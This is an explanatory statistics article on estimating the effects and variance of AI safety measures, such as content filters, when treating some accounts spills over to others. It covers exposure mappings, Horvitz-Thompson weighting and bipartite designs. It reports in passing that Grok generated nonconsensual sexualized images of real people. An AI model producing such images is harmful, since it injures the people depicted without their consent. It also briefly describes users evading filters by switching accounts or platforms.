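# Conservative variance estimation under interference, and whether it fits AI safety measures that affect unexposed users

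## How a safety measure can affect people who never meet it

Conservative variance estimation under interference is a statistical technique for randomized experiments in which treating one participant can affect another. The political scientists Peter Aronow and Cyrus Samii set out the best-known version in 2017. Their version estimates these indirect effects and gives each estimate a standard error (a measure of how far chance alone could have moved it) that should err on the large side. AI companies face the same problem when they test a safety measure, which is a change to a deployed AI system that should reduce harm, such as a content filter or a policy on which requests the system refuses. If a company switches a filter on for half of its accounts, the filter can also affect people outside that half.

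### The ordinary experiment

An A/B test is a randomized experiment on the users of a live service. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes the typical version for recommendation algorithms, in which the company randomly assigns each user to a treatment or control group and compares the groups on a metric such as clicks or revenue. For a safety measure, the unit is usually an account, and the treatment is having the measure switched on. The outcome might be the number of abusive images the account makes in a week. The company then calculates the difference between the average for treated accounts and the average for control accounts.

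In the standard theory behind the subtraction, every account has two potential outcomes, one with the filter and one without. Both are fixed numbers, and the company sees only one of them. Suppose four accounts would make 5, 3, 3 and 1 abusive images without the filter, and one fewer each with it. The true average effect is −1. If the company filters two of the four at random, there are six possible pairs. Two pairs give an estimated effect of +1, which would wrongly suggest that the filter causes abuse, two give −1 and two give −3. The six estimates average −1, so the method is right on average.

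The accounts behave according to the same fixed numbers in all six draws, so the random assignment is the only source of chance. Statisticians call the known probabilities of the possible assignments the design. The standard error, which is the typical spread of the possible results around their average, is 1.63 here.

A real company sees only one draw, so it has to estimate the standard error from the data. It then usually reports a 95% confidence interval, which runs from about two standard errors below the estimate to two above. In a large test, this interval contains the true effect in roughly 95 of every 100 draws, as long as the estimate is right on average and the estimated standard error is not too small.

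All of this relies on the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), which says that an account's outcome depends only on its own treatment. Without it, two potential outcomes per account are not enough. In *Causal Inference Under Network Interference*, Bhadra and Schweinberger (2025) write the outcome as a function of everyone's assignment, which gives each of N units 2^N potential outcomes, or more than a million each for twenty accounts.

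Interference occurs when one unit's treatment affects another unit's outcome, and that effect is called a spillover. Bhadra and Schweinberger illustrate it with clothing advertisements aimed at some teenagers on social media. A targeted teenager may share the advertisement with a friend, or may buy the clothes and wear them where the friend sees and admires them. They reserve "spillover" for the sharing and call the imitation "contagion", but both violate the assumption of no interference. They also point out that outcomes recorded at a single moment cannot establish contagion. Two friends may dress alike because one copied the other, or because something unrecorded influenced them both.

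### Routes from a filtered account to other people

A safety measure most directly affects people who never meet it by changing the AI's output. Personal agents, AI programs that act for a user across other services, now routinely deal with people who never signed up for them. OpenAI's Dots can send emails and make purchases, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* when the company extended them to its $20-a-month subscribers on December 2, 2026. The examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* include rearranging shifts at a volunteer event and starting a refund request with a shop. The volunteers and the shop's staff receive the agent's output whether or not they have an account. If OpenAI tested a stricter rule on what a Dot may write to strangers, much of the benefit would go to those strangers, some of whom would be OpenAI customers in the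 control group and others of whom would not be in the experiment at all.

Output can also harm the people it depicts. In early 2026, users of the social network X had its chatbot Grok edit photographs of real people into sexual images. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images in nine days and estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualized images of women. Later that winter, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, sampled about 50,000 public conversations in which Grok had produced an image. About 3% yielded a sexualized image of a real person made without consent. Private individuals made up 22.7% of the targets, and a person could be targeted without having used Grok. An A/B test that records only what happens to the person typing the request would miss the main harm. In November 2026, two state attorneys general sued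 several of Elon Musk's companies over the images, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

A user who is refused in one place can also take the request elsewhere. X restricted the image feature on January 14, 2026, but users could still turn to the separate Grok app, which reportedly continued to undress people in photographs (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*).

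A better-documented move began in May 2025, when Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, banned models built to reproduce real people's likenesses. Users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, a larger model-sharing site, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) also describes the episode and adds that some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests. The 5,000 figure counts models rather than images, so it doesn't measure how much of the abuse continued after the move. The paper holds that safeguards at one company remain worthwhile even when another company has none.

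Displacement is even easier for someone with several accounts. Fontana and his co-authors harmlessly used ten accounts of their own to collect data, because a single account would have been more likely to hit X's rate limits or be blocked. A person with worse intentions can spread requests in the same way. If a company filters each account independently with probability one half, the chance that all ten of a person's accounts are filtered is 1 in 1,024. Almost everyone with ten accounts therefore still has at least one unfiltered account, and the control group then includes misuse displaced by the treatment.

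Accounts with no personal connection can still compete for the same resources. If a filter passes doubtful cases to human reviewers who also handle complaints from unfiltered accounts, those complaints wait longer, and the treatment leaves the control group worse off. Accounts also share computing capacity. Forlini reports that the head of ChatGPT's consumer business called Dots "compute-heavy" and said that offering them widely would take a breakthrough in efficiency. A safety check that runs a second model over every step an agent takes would use some of that scarce capacity and could slow the service for everybody. A policy that refuses long, compute-intensive tasks early would free some of it.

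Users may also copy requests they see others make. On X, Grok's replies appear in the public thread where somebody asked for them, so each successful request shows other users how to make one. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) lists "same edit for her" and "in this style please" among the common requests on the message board 4chan, and these presumably refer to an image that someone has already posted. A filter that stops the early, visible cases might therefore prevent later ones on accounts it never acted on. This is a conjecture, and it would be hard to test because there is no record of everyone a norm influences.

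### Retraining on everyone's logs

AI companies commonly train new versions of a model on records of how people used the old ones. If records from the treatment and control groups are pooled, the treatment reaches the control group through the model, even if users never interact. Jennifer Brennan and colleagues named the resulting error symbiosis bias. Li and colleagues explain that the name refers to how two algorithms come to depend on each other when they learn from shared data.

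The most recent test of this comes from advertising. In *BAFF*, Oh, Youn and colleagues (September 2026) studied real-time bidding, in which companies bid in an automatic auction for each advertising slot. Their firm's model chooses an advertisement and a price. The firm logs whether the viewer clicked only if the bid wins, so lost auctions leave no record to learn from. During an A/B test, a new model B that trains on the pooled log therefore learns partly from advertisements that the old model A picked, in auctions that B might have lost.

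They first measured the distortion in a simulation, where they could know the right answer. In one simulated world, B served all the traffic, and they trained a reference model on the resulting log. In a parallel world, A and B each served half. They then compared the choices of models trained on the mixed records with those of the reference model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more.

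A model trained on the full pooled log scored 6.61 thousandths on average over ten runs, where lower is better. One trained only on B's own records scored 0.80. The best result, 0.51, came from training on B's records plus the roughly 22% of A's records for which B would have chosen the same advertisement. Sharing nothing was therefore much better than sharing everything, but worse than sharing selectively, because B had less to learn from.

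The live trial is harder to interpret. It covered one advertiser on one exchange, with about 1.25 million bid requests a day. The reference model served alone for two days, A and B split the traffic for the next two, and then five frozen models ran side by side for three days. The reference model's cost per click was 19.58 in local currency (95% interval 13.33 to 32.16), while the cost for the model trained on fully shared logs was 9.73 (5.95 to 20.08). A manager would have read this as a halving of costs, but the correct figure for B was the higher one, 19.58.

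Yet the model trained on none of A's records came out at 10.74, almost as far off, and sharing cannot explain that gap. That model learned from about half as much traffic as the reference, and from different days, and either difference could matter with samples this small. Oh and colleagues base their argument on the ranking of the methods, not on the size of the differences. The simulation is better evidence that shared logs distort a comparison.

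No study in this line of work tested a refusal policy, but the mechanism readily applies to one. Accounts under the policy produce logs with more refusals and fewer harmful answers. A model retrained on logs from all accounts may then refuse more often for the control group too, in which case the policy's own effect would shrink the measured difference between the groups.

### What a spillover does to the comparison

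The company usually wants to know the global effect, the difference between treating everyone and treating no one. In *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems*, Overman, Shirani and Bayati (2026) try to estimate a version of this effect for platforms where people and AI-run accounts mix. They measure only the effect on people, but include effects that reach them through either kind of account. In their setting, the experimenter cannot see which accounts are linked or which are human.

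A hypothetical filter shows how far the ordinary comparison can be from the global effect. With no filter, every 100 accounts make 10 abusive images a week. With the filter on all accounts, they make 4, so the global effect is −6. The company filters a random half of the accounts and compares them with the other half.

| During the test | Filtered accounts | Unfiltered accounts | Treated minus control |
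|---|---|---|---|
| No spillover | 4 | 10 | −6 |
| Protection spreads | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| Misuse moves to unfiltered accounts | 4 | 16 | −12 |

When protection spreads, perhaps because there are fewer images to imitate, the control group also improves and the comparison shows only half of the benefit. When people who are refused switch to an unfiltered account, the comparison shows twice the benefit. In that last row, the two groups together still average 10, as they would with no filter, so the test shows a large success in a week when the filter prevented nothing. Both effects can occur in one experiment, and the stronger one then determines whether the comparison understates or overstates the benefit.

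More data does not help, because with a million accounts the standard error becomes tiny and the confidence interval closes in on −3 or −12. The standard error can also be wrong. The usual formula treats each account's result as independent information, but when treating one account changes the outcomes of many others at once, the data contain less information than the formula assumes.

Aronow and Samii designed their method to deal with both problems. The analyst defines a handful of exposures, such as "not filtered, but has a filtered contact", so each account has one potential outcome per exposure rather than two or 2^N. The standard error allows for accounts whose exposures depend on the same random draw. To define the exposures, the analyst has to know which accounts can affect which. A company can look up who messaged whom, but it may not know who owns a second account, and a retrained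 model or a changed norm can affect every account at once. Can a standard error built for interference be trusted when a safety measure spreads in these ways?

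## What it means to be exposed, and three senses of "never exposed"

In an exposure mapping, the analyst specifies whose filters can affect whom, and therefore who counts as unaffected. "Never exposed to the filter" could describe three kinds of people: an unfiltered user whose friend has the filter, an unfiltered user with no filtered friends, and a woman without an account who appears in an image someone else requested.

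### The exposure mapping

Aronow and Samii define the mapping as a function f(z, θᵢ) in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (2013), which became their 2017 article. Here z lists which accounts have the filter and which do not, and θᵢ describes account i, usually by listing its contacts. The function returns a label, the exposure, for what account i experiences. Suppose account 1 has no filter and two contacts, accounts 2 and 3. Account 1 gets the same label, "not filtered, but has a filtered contact", whether account 2, account 3 or both have the filter.

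Their basic network mapping has four labels, based on whether an account has the filter and whether at least one of its contacts does. The labels are baseline exposure (neither), indirect only (a filtered contact but no filter), direct only (a filter but no filtered contact) and both.

The labels are useful if we assume that an account's outcome is the same under any two assignments that give it the same label. Each account then has four potential outcomes instead of 2^N. This means it cannot matter which contact has the filter, how many contacts have it, or what happens among the contacts' own contacts. For example, an account with 200 friends must behave the same way whether one of them has the filter or all 200 do.

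The economist Charles Manski used an equivalent function, whose outputs he called effective treatments. In *Identification of treatment response with social interactions*, Manski (2013) calls the assumption constant treatment response and describes two extremes. At one, only a person's own treatment matters, as in an ordinary A/B test. *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach* (2025) calls this exposure mapping "individualistic". At the other, interactions are unrestricted, so every possible assignment needs its own label. Aronow and Samii point out that an experiment could then provide no useful information about the average effect of an exposure.

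Analysts work between these two extremes. *Graph Cluster Randomization* (Ugander, Karrer and colleagues, 2013), a paper from Facebook and Cornell, lists several conditions under which a user counts as living in a world where everyone is treated: all of the user's contacts have the treatment, or at least a fixed number do, or at least a fixed fraction do. A stricter definition assumes less, but fewer users will meet it. If a company applies a filter to 10% of users at random, the chance that a user and all five of their contacts have the filter is one in a million.

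A mapping also has two uses that are easy to confuse. It defines the comparison of interest, and it encodes an assumption about how effects spread. Sävje (2021) separates the two in *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings*, using the example of a vaccine study of transmission within households. The researchers can define exposure by household without believing that the pathogen never passes between households. Similarly, a company can ask what happens to unfiltered accounts with a filtered contact without believing that the filter has no other side effects. Aronow and Samii's guarantees, however, require the mapping to serve both uses.

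### How often each exposure occurs

The method also requires the probability that each account receives each exposure. Suppose a company filters each account independently with probability p, and an account has k contacts. The account is unfiltered with probability 1 − p, and all k contacts are unfiltered with probability (1 − p)^k. The baseline probability is the product of the two, (1 − p)^(k+1). The probability of at least one filtered contact is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The other exposure probabilities are calculated in the same way.

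| Exposure | Probability | p = 0.1, k = 5 | p = 0.5, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | (1 − p)^(k+1) | 0.531 | 0.0000005 |
| Indirect only | (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)^k) | 0.369 | just under 0.5 |
| Direct only | p(1 − p)^k | 0.059 | 0.0000005 |
| Both | p(1 − (1 − p)^k) | 0.041 | just under 0.5 |

With 10% of accounts filtered and five contacts each, over half of the accounts are at baseline and more than a third are indirectly exposed, so the company can compare the two groups. An even split suits an ordinary A/B test, but with half of the accounts filtered and 20 contacts each, an account's probability of being at baseline is about 5 in 10 million. A test on a million such accounts would average about half an account at baseline, which leaves almost none for comparison.

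Positivity requires every account to have a nonzero chance of every exposure in the comparison. Some accounts don't meet this requirement. For example, a user with no contacts can never be indirectly exposed. In such cases, Aronow and Samii restrict the analysis to accounts that can receive all the exposures. Tiny probabilities are also a problem because the estimator divides each outcome by the probability of observing it. In the 50% test, this would give one baseline account a weight of about 2.1 million.

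Every estimator that is right on average for all possible sets of outcomes faces this difficulty. Karwa, Airoldi and Rubin (2026), in *Average versus expected causal effects under interference*, prove that the variance of any such estimator has a floor, which rises as the smallest relevant exposure probability falls. Under independent assignment, their variance bound for the standard estimator shrinks to zero only if the largest number of contacts stays below roughly ln(n) / (2 ln(1/(1 − p))), where n is the number of accounts. For a million accounts, this is about 10 contacts when p is 0.5 and 66 when p is 0.1. These numbers are only rough guides because the formula describes a rate of growth. Redefining the exposures does not help if one side of the comparison is still accounts with no treated contacts.

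The problem is worse in real networks because some people have many more contacts than others. Aronow and Samii ran a simulation on friendships from 144 American school classes, treating a tenth of the students. The most popular student had 39 friends and a probability of only 0.00067 of being treated while none of those friends were. If a company drops its best-connected accounts for this reason, its results leave out accounts that may matter most, such as an abusive account with thousands of followers.

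When a design is too complicated for a formula, the analyst can rerun the random draw on a computer and count how often each account gets each exposure. Aronow and Samii's rule requires at least 10,593 reruns to keep the relative bias from this step within half a percent when the smallest probability is 0.0005. For the baseline probability in the 50% test, the same rule gives about 11 million.

A better remedy is to change the design. Lowering p to 0.05 for accounts with 20 contacts raises the baseline probability to 0.34 and makes the probability of indirect exposure only 0.61. The company could also filter whole clusters of linked accounts together, as Ugander and colleagues propose. If an account and its 20 contacts fall into three clusters, and each cluster has a 50% chance of being filtered, the baseline probability is 1/8. This approach depends on the network dividing neatly into clusters.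 *Randomized Graph Cluster Randomization* (2020) gives a guaranteed minimum for such probabilities, but the minimum falls exponentially with a measure of how fast neighborhoods grow. In real networks that measure can be around 100, which makes the minimum too small to be useful.

Karwa and colleagues offer a design for experiments with spillovers. Every account draws a random number and becomes a seed if its number is lower than those of all its contacts, so no two seeds are contacts. The company then filters each seed with probability q and filters nobody else. An account with more contacts has more potential seeds around it, but each is less likely to become one, so the expected number of seeds among its contacts stays roughly the same. With q at one half, in a large network where everyone has the same large number of contacts and contacts seldom overlap, about 39% of accounts are indirectly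 exposed and 61% are at baseline. These proportions change for hubs with far more contacts than their neighbors. The design also filters very few accounts, so it provides little evidence about what would happen if everyone had the filter.

### Three people who never met the filter

The first case is an unfiltered user whose friend has the filter. She is exposed only indirectly, and she is the person the method serves best. The company can estimate the average effect of having a filtered contact by comparing accounts like hers with baseline accounts. The filter may help her if the friend stops sending her abusive images, or harm her if the friend asks her to make the images instead. Aronow and Samii note that their mapping does not separate effects that come straight from a peer's treatment from effects that pass through a change in the peer's behavior, so the estimate combines both. Because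 it is an average, it also cannot show what happened to her in particular.

The effect on a user with no filter and no filtered contacts is zero by assumption. The mapping gives her the same label she would have if the company had filtered nobody, so her outcome must also be the same. The method can estimate the average outcome of users like her, and it uses that average as the baseline for everyone else. It cannot detect whether the test affected these users. If the test made abusive requests less visible across the whole site, and she made fewer of them as a result, the baseline would include that change.

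Researchers can sometimes keep indirectly affected people out of the unexposed group by adding a category to the exposure mapping. Aronow and Samii also analyze a field experiment on an anti-conflict program, in which 28 of 56 schools hosted the program and half of a selected group of students in each host school took part. A non-participant in a host school with no participating friends could still have noticed a change in the school's atmosphere. Aronow and Samii therefore labeled such students "school exposure" and reserved "no exposure" for students in schools without the program. They also restricted the analysis to the 2,050 selected students, because the others could never have taken part and including them would have violated positivity. An AI company could do something similar by leaving whole countries out of a test, provided that misuse rarely crosses their borders.

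The woman in the image, by contrast, has no account to filter and no outcome in the company's usual records, so an analysis that compares accounts cannot estimate any effect on her. To estimate one, the company would have to measure something about her, such as how many sexualized images of her the system produced, and know which accounts might have requested them.

### Treating one group and measuring another

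Statisticians call a study bipartite if it treats one set of units and measures outcomes in another. Zigler and Papadogeorgou (2018), in *Bipartite Causal Inference with Interference*, introduced the setting with 473 American power plants and 23,458 zip codes. They studied whether equipment that cuts nitrogen oxide emissions reduced hospital admissions for cardiovascular disease among people on Medicare, the public health insurance mainly for older Americans. The equipment is installed at power plants, while admissions are counted by zip code. Wind carries pollution from many plants to the same place, so each zip code has an "interference set" of upwind plants whose equipment might affect admissions there. This kind of interference can arise even if no patient's admission affects another's. The study was observational, but randomized experiments can have the same structure.

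*Causal inference with bipartite designs* (2020) calls the units that receive treatment diversion units and the units with measured outcomes outcome units. For an image filter, the accounts are diversion units and the people in the images are outcome units. Aronow and Samii's mapping carries over, except that the exponent is k instead of k + 1 because an outcome unit has no treatment of its own. If k accounts might request images of a woman, she has the baseline exposure when none of them has the filter, which happens with probability (1 − p)^k. With 20 such accounts and half of all accounts filtered, this probability is still about one in a million.

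*Design and Analysis of Bipartite Experiments under a Linear Exposure-Response Model* (Harshaw, Sävje and colleagues, 2021) avoids the need for such rare exposures by assuming that each outcome changes linearly with exposure. An outcome unit's exposure, xᵢ, is the weighted share of its linked diversion units that have the treatment, and ranges from 0 to 1. Its outcome is αᵢ + βᵢxᵢ, where αᵢ and βᵢ can differ for every person. Suppose four equally active accounts make 8 images of a woman a week, and would make 2 if all four had the filter. Her βᵢ is the change from no filters to all filters, which is −6. Under the model, filtering one account sets her exposure at 0.25 and lowers the count to 6.5. The average of βᵢ over everyone depicted is the average total treatment effect, and every partial exposure gives some information about it.

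A straight-line response is a strong assumption when users can switch accounts. If one person runs all four accounts, filtering three of them may change nothing because the fourth can make all 8 images, so the whole benefit comes from adding the last filter. Harshaw and colleagues show that when the response isn't linear, their estimator recovers a best linear approximation to the average response. That approximation can be far from the effect of filtering every account.

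The company also has to know the links between accounts and the people depicted. Harshaw and colleagues say that a marketplace can often approximate its links from past records. For a safety measure, those records should come from before the test, because *Estimating Total Effects in Bipartite Experiments with Spillovers and Partial Eligibility* (Tan, Bayati and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the treatment does not change who is linked to whom. A working filter stops some accounts from ever producing an image of someone, which removes links that the company would otherwise have logged.

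Tan and colleagues study experiments in which only some units on the treatment side can receive the treatment. They mainly estimate the effect on those units, then extend the method to the units that cannot receive it. In their example, a ride-hailing app promotes economy cars, and drivers of premium cars cannot get the promotion but may lose or gain passengers because of it. They define the primary total treatment effect as the effect on economy cars of promoting all of them instead of none. The secondary total treatment effect is the effect of the same change on premium cars. Accounts on an old version of an AI service that cannot run the new filter are like the premium cars, because refused users may move to them. In one of the paper's two field experiments, correcting for interference reversed the sign of the main decision metric.

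Research on bipartite experiments now also covers standard errors. *EARL* (2026) presents an estimator, with variance formulas, for the effect of a rollout to the whole population when the experiment assigns only part of the treatment side. It also cites an earlier analysis with a conservative variance estimator. So a company can also estimate variance conservatively for people outside its service, if it can measure their outcomes and knows how they are linked to the treatment side.

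### The effect a launch decision needs

Several effects could reasonably be called "the effect of the filter", and they can differ widely. Suppose every account has five contacts and the four-way mapping is correct. In a week, 100 accounts make 10 abusive images at baseline, 8 with indirect exposure only, 5 with direct exposure only, and 4 with both.

The indirect effect is the outcome for unfiltered accounts that have a filtered contact minus the outcome for baseline accounts, which here is 8 − 10 = −2. It measures how much the filter protects people who don't have it.

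*Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference* (Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens, 2017) defines the expected average treatment effect (EATE). For one account, the effect is the difference between its outcome with its own filter on and its outcome with that filter off, while everyone else's filter stays as the random draw set it. The EATE averages this difference over all accounts, and then over all the draws that the design could produce. When the company filters 10% of accounts, 59% of accounts have no filtered contact, and their own filter changes their outcome by −5. For the other 41%, the change is −4, so the EATE is about −4.6. When the company filters half of the accounts, the EATE is about −4.0, even though the filter and the users are the same.

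For the global effect, Ugander and colleagues imagine two parallel universes, one where everyone has the filter and one where nobody does. No two users can be in different universes at the same time. Here the effect is 4 − 10 = −6.

| Effect | What changes | Images per 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect effect | An unfiltered account gains a filtered contact | −2 |
| EATE, 10% filtered | One account's own filter | −4.6 |
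| EATE, 50% filtered | One account's own filter | −4.0 |
| Wider rollout | Share of filtered accounts rises from 10% to 50% | −2.7 |
| Global effect | Everyone's filter | −6 |

An ordinary A/B test with independent assignment estimates the EATE. Sävje and colleagues show that the usual estimators come close to it in large samples if interference is limited, even when the analyst does not know the network. This helps a researcher who wants to know what a treatment did in the experiment as run. But the EATE leaves out what each account's filter does for everyone else, which is much of what a launch would change.

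Under other designs, the usual comparison can even have the opposite sign from the global effect. Imagine that accounts come in pairs, that the company filters exactly one account in each pair, and that a filter has no effect on its own account but reduces the partner's output by 2 images. Each filtered account makes 10 images, and its unfiltered partner makes 8. The comparison gives +2, as if the filter caused abuse, while the EATE is 0 and the global effect is −2. Sävje and colleagues call the +2 an average distributional shift effect, a quantity that goes back to work by Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran. It arises because changing one account's treatment under this design also changes its partner's.

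A company deciding whether to launch a safety measure for everyone needs the global effect, because it measures the result of that choice. If the launch will stop at some share of accounts, the company should compare the average outcomes at the starting and final shares, a difference that Karwa and colleagues call an expected policy effect. In the example, going from 10% to 50% lowers the average from 8.7 to 6.0 images. The indirect effect is also worth reporting because it shows whether the measure helps or harms people who do not have it, but it cannot replace the global effect.

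Under the four-way mapping, the company could get the global effect by subtracting the baseline average from the average for accounts with both exposures. But in the 10% test, about 80% of the accounts with a filtered contact have exactly one, while after a launch all five contacts would have the filter. The −6 is correct only if one filtered contact has the same effect as five, and the test has almost no accounts with five filtered contacts to check this.

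All the figures in the table are numbers of images per 100 accounts, so they do not show how many people were depicted or how often each one was. To define a global effect on those people, the company would have to compare the same two worlds with the people depicted as the outcome units.

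## How the estimator and its conservative variance work

To estimate any of these effects, a company needs the average outcome under an exposure that only some accounts received, and those accounts are not a fair sample of all accounts. An account with many contacts is likely to have at least one with the filter, so the indirectly exposed group contains more well-connected accounts than the baseline group. If well-connected accounts also make more abusive images, comparing the two groups directly will show a difference that the filter did not cause.

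### Weighting by the probability of exposure

Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson solved this problem for surveys in 1952, when they gave more weight to people who had a smaller chance of selection. Aronow and Samii apply the same idea to exposures. Let Dᵢ be the exposure that account i receives, Yᵢ its observed outcome, and πᵢ(d) its probability of receiving exposure d. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator of the total outcome under d is

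T̂(d) = Σᵢ 1[Dᵢ = d] × Yᵢ / πᵢ(d)

The term 1[Dᵢ = d] is 1 if account i received d and 0 otherwise. An account that had a one-in-four chance of the exposure therefore counts four times. To estimate the effect of d relative to a comparison exposure c, the company subtracts one total from the other and divides by the number of accounts:

τ̂ = (T̂(d) − T̂(c)) / N

The proof that T̂(d) is right on average takes two lines. Let yᵢ(d) be the potential outcome of account i under d. Only the indicator is random, and its average over all possible draws is πᵢ(d), so

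E[T̂(d)] = Σᵢ E(1[Dᵢ = d]) × yᵢ(d) / πᵢ(d)

= Σᵢ πᵢ(d) × yᵢ(d) / πᵢ(d) = Σᵢ yᵢ(d)

The first line uses the exposure mapping, because it replaces the observed outcome Yᵢ with a single fixed number yᵢ(d).

Slides by Aronow and Samii (2012), *Estimating average causal effects under general interference between units*, give a small example. Four people stand in a line, and one, chosen at random, sees an advertisement. Anyone next to that person is indirectly exposed, and the rest are controls. The people at the ends each have a one-in-four chance of indirect exposure, and the two in the middle each have a one-in-two chance. With the slides' invented opinion scores, the true average effect of indirect exposure is −1.

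| Who sees the advertisement | Plain difference in averages | Horvitz-Thompson estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | −1.0 | −5.5 |
| Person 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Person 3 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Person 4 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Average | 0.25 | −1.0 |

On average, the plain difference has the wrong sign. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate is right on average but varies much more, and in three of the four draws the plain difference is closer to the truth. A larger experiment would reduce the noise but not the bias. The bias was serious in Aronow and Samii's simulation on school friendships, where the outcome was a student's number of after-school activities. The true indirect effect was about half an activity, and the plain difference overshot it by 0.42. None of the 500 simulated 95% intervals for the plain difference contained the true effect. The Horvitz-Thompson estimates had no visible bias.

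### The variance, term by term

The standard error is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance between the estimate and its own mean. For the total under one exposure, the variance is

Var T̂(d) = Σᵢ yᵢ(d)² × (1 − πᵢ(d)) / πᵢ(d) + Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ yᵢ(d) yⱼ(d) × [πᵢⱼ(d, d) / (πᵢ(d) πⱼ(d)) − 1]

The first sum has one term for each account, which is the account's squared outcome multiplied by a weight. The weight is 1 if the account's exposure probability is 0.5, 9 if it is 0.1, and 1,999 if it is 0.0005.

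The second sum has a term for each pair of accounts i and j. Each term contains the joint exposure probability πᵢⱼ(d, d), the chance that both accounts receive d in the same experiment. If the two exposures are independent, the square bracket is zero and the pair adds nothing. If they tend to occur together, the bracket is positive. If they can never occur together, it is −1.

These pair terms can be far larger than the account terms. Suppose 1,000 accounts each have five contacts, and the only contact they share is one very popular account. The company filters each account independently with probability 10%. Each of the 1,000 has a baseline probability of 0.531 and would make one abusive image at baseline. The account terms then total about 880. Every pair shares one contact, which makes its bracket 1/9, so the 999,000 ordered pairs contribute 111,000. A formula that treated the accounts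 as independent would give a standard error about 11 times too small. The accounts are dependent because none of the 1,000 is at baseline if the popular account gets the filter.

The variance of the estimated effect combines the two totals:

Var τ̂ = [Var T̂(d) + Var T̂(c) − 2 Cov(T̂(d), T̂(c))] / N²

The covariance measures how the two totals move together:

Cov(T̂(d), T̂(c)) = Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ yᵢ(d) yⱼ(c) × [πᵢⱼ(d, c) / (πᵢ(d) πⱼ(c)) − 1] − Σᵢ yᵢ(d) yᵢ(c)

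Here πᵢⱼ(d, c) is the probability that i receives d while j receives c. The last sum pairs each account with itself.

### Products that no experiment can reveal

The company chose the design, so it knows every probability in these formulas. The products of potential outcomes are unknown, and the company can estimate a product only if both outcomes can be observed in the same experiment.

The product yᵢ(d) yᵢ(c) can never be observed, because an account cannot receive two exposures at once. This problem exists in every A/B test, even without interference.

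Interference also makes some combinations of exposures impossible for two different accounts. If a user is filtered, each of their contacts has a filtered contact and so cannot be at baseline. The next table shows which exposures two linked accounts can have at the same time under the four-way mapping, assuming the company filters accounts independently and each account also has a contact that the other lacks.

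| | Baseline | Indirect only | Direct only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | possible | possible | never | never |
| Indirect only | possible | possible | possible | possible |
| Direct only | never | possible | never | never |
| Both | never | possible | never | possible |

Two linked accounts can't both be "direct only", because each would then have a filtered contact. The number of missing products depends on which exposures are compared. The indirect effect compares "indirect only" with baseline, and linked accounts create few missing products in that comparison. Under this mapping, the global effect compares "both" with baseline, so every link in the network creates products that the company can never observe.

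The design can also create impossible pairs. If a company filters whole clusters together, two accounts in one cluster never have different treatments. Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, used a design that avoids this. They assigned clusters of Nigerian X users to see or not see videos against ethnic hatred, with equal probability, then independently flipped each user's assignment with probability 0.18. For any two users in the same cluster, the flips create a 15% chance that the first is treated and the second is a control.

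Harshaw, Middleton and Sävje (2026) prove in *Optimized variance estimation under interference and complex experimental designs* that an unbiased estimator of such a variance exists only if every unobservable product has a weight of zero. The product of an account's own two outcomes is unobservable and practically always has some weight, so there is practically never an unbiased estimator. Adding accounts does not help, because each one adds another unobservable product.

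Leaving out the missing terms can make the variance estimate too small. For two accounts that can never both receive d, the true variance contains −yᵢ(d) yⱼ(d). If both outcomes are positive, this term is negative, so leaving it out makes the estimate too large, which is the safe direction. If the outcomes have opposite signs, leaving it out makes the estimate too small. *Design-based Estimation and Inference on Quantile Exposure Effect under General Interference* (2026) addresses a similar problem for effects on quantiles, such as the median. The usual variance estimator there subtracts one common average from every unit's score. Without interference it errs only upward, but with interference it can err in either direction, so the paper adds an explicit correction.

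### From Neyman's crop trials to Young's inequality

Jerzy Neyman dealt with the simpler problem, that one unit can't be observed under two treatments, in a 1923 Polish paper translated into English as Splawa-Neyman (1990), *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*. He wanted to compare crop varieties across the plots of a field. He imagined an urn for each variety, containing one ball per plot marked with the yield that variety would give there. Drawing a plot's ball from one urn removes that plot's balls from all the others, so only one variety's yield can be observed on each plot.

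His formula for the variance of the difference between two varieties includes r, the correlation between their yields on the same plot. He had no direct way of calculating r, so he concluded that it was "necessary to take r = 1", the highest possible value, which gives the largest variance. He warned that too large a standard deviation can make a real difference look like chance.

Harshaw and colleagues give a modern version for an experiment that treats exactly half of n units, without interference. The true variance is

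(σ₁² + σ₀² + 2ρ) / (n − 1)

where σ₁² and σ₀² are the variances of the treated and untreated potential outcomes across units, and ρ is the covariance between them. The covariance is never larger than σ₁σ₀, which is Neyman's r = 1. That product in turn is never larger than (σ₁² + σ₀²)/2. Substituting gives a variance bound that contains no unobservable quantity:

2(σ₁² + σ₀²) / (n − 1)

This bound is exact when the filter has the same effect on every account, and too large when effects differ. In the earlier A/B test, the filter cuts four accounts' 5, 3, 3 and 1 images by one each. Both variances are 2 and ρ is also 2, so the true variance and the bound are both 8/3, which gives a standard error of 1.63. If the filter instead left the same accounts with 0, 2, 2 and 4 images, the average effect would still be −1 and both variances would still be 2, but ρ would be −2. All six possible draws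 would then give an estimate of exactly −1, so the true standard error would be zero, while the bound would still give 1.63.

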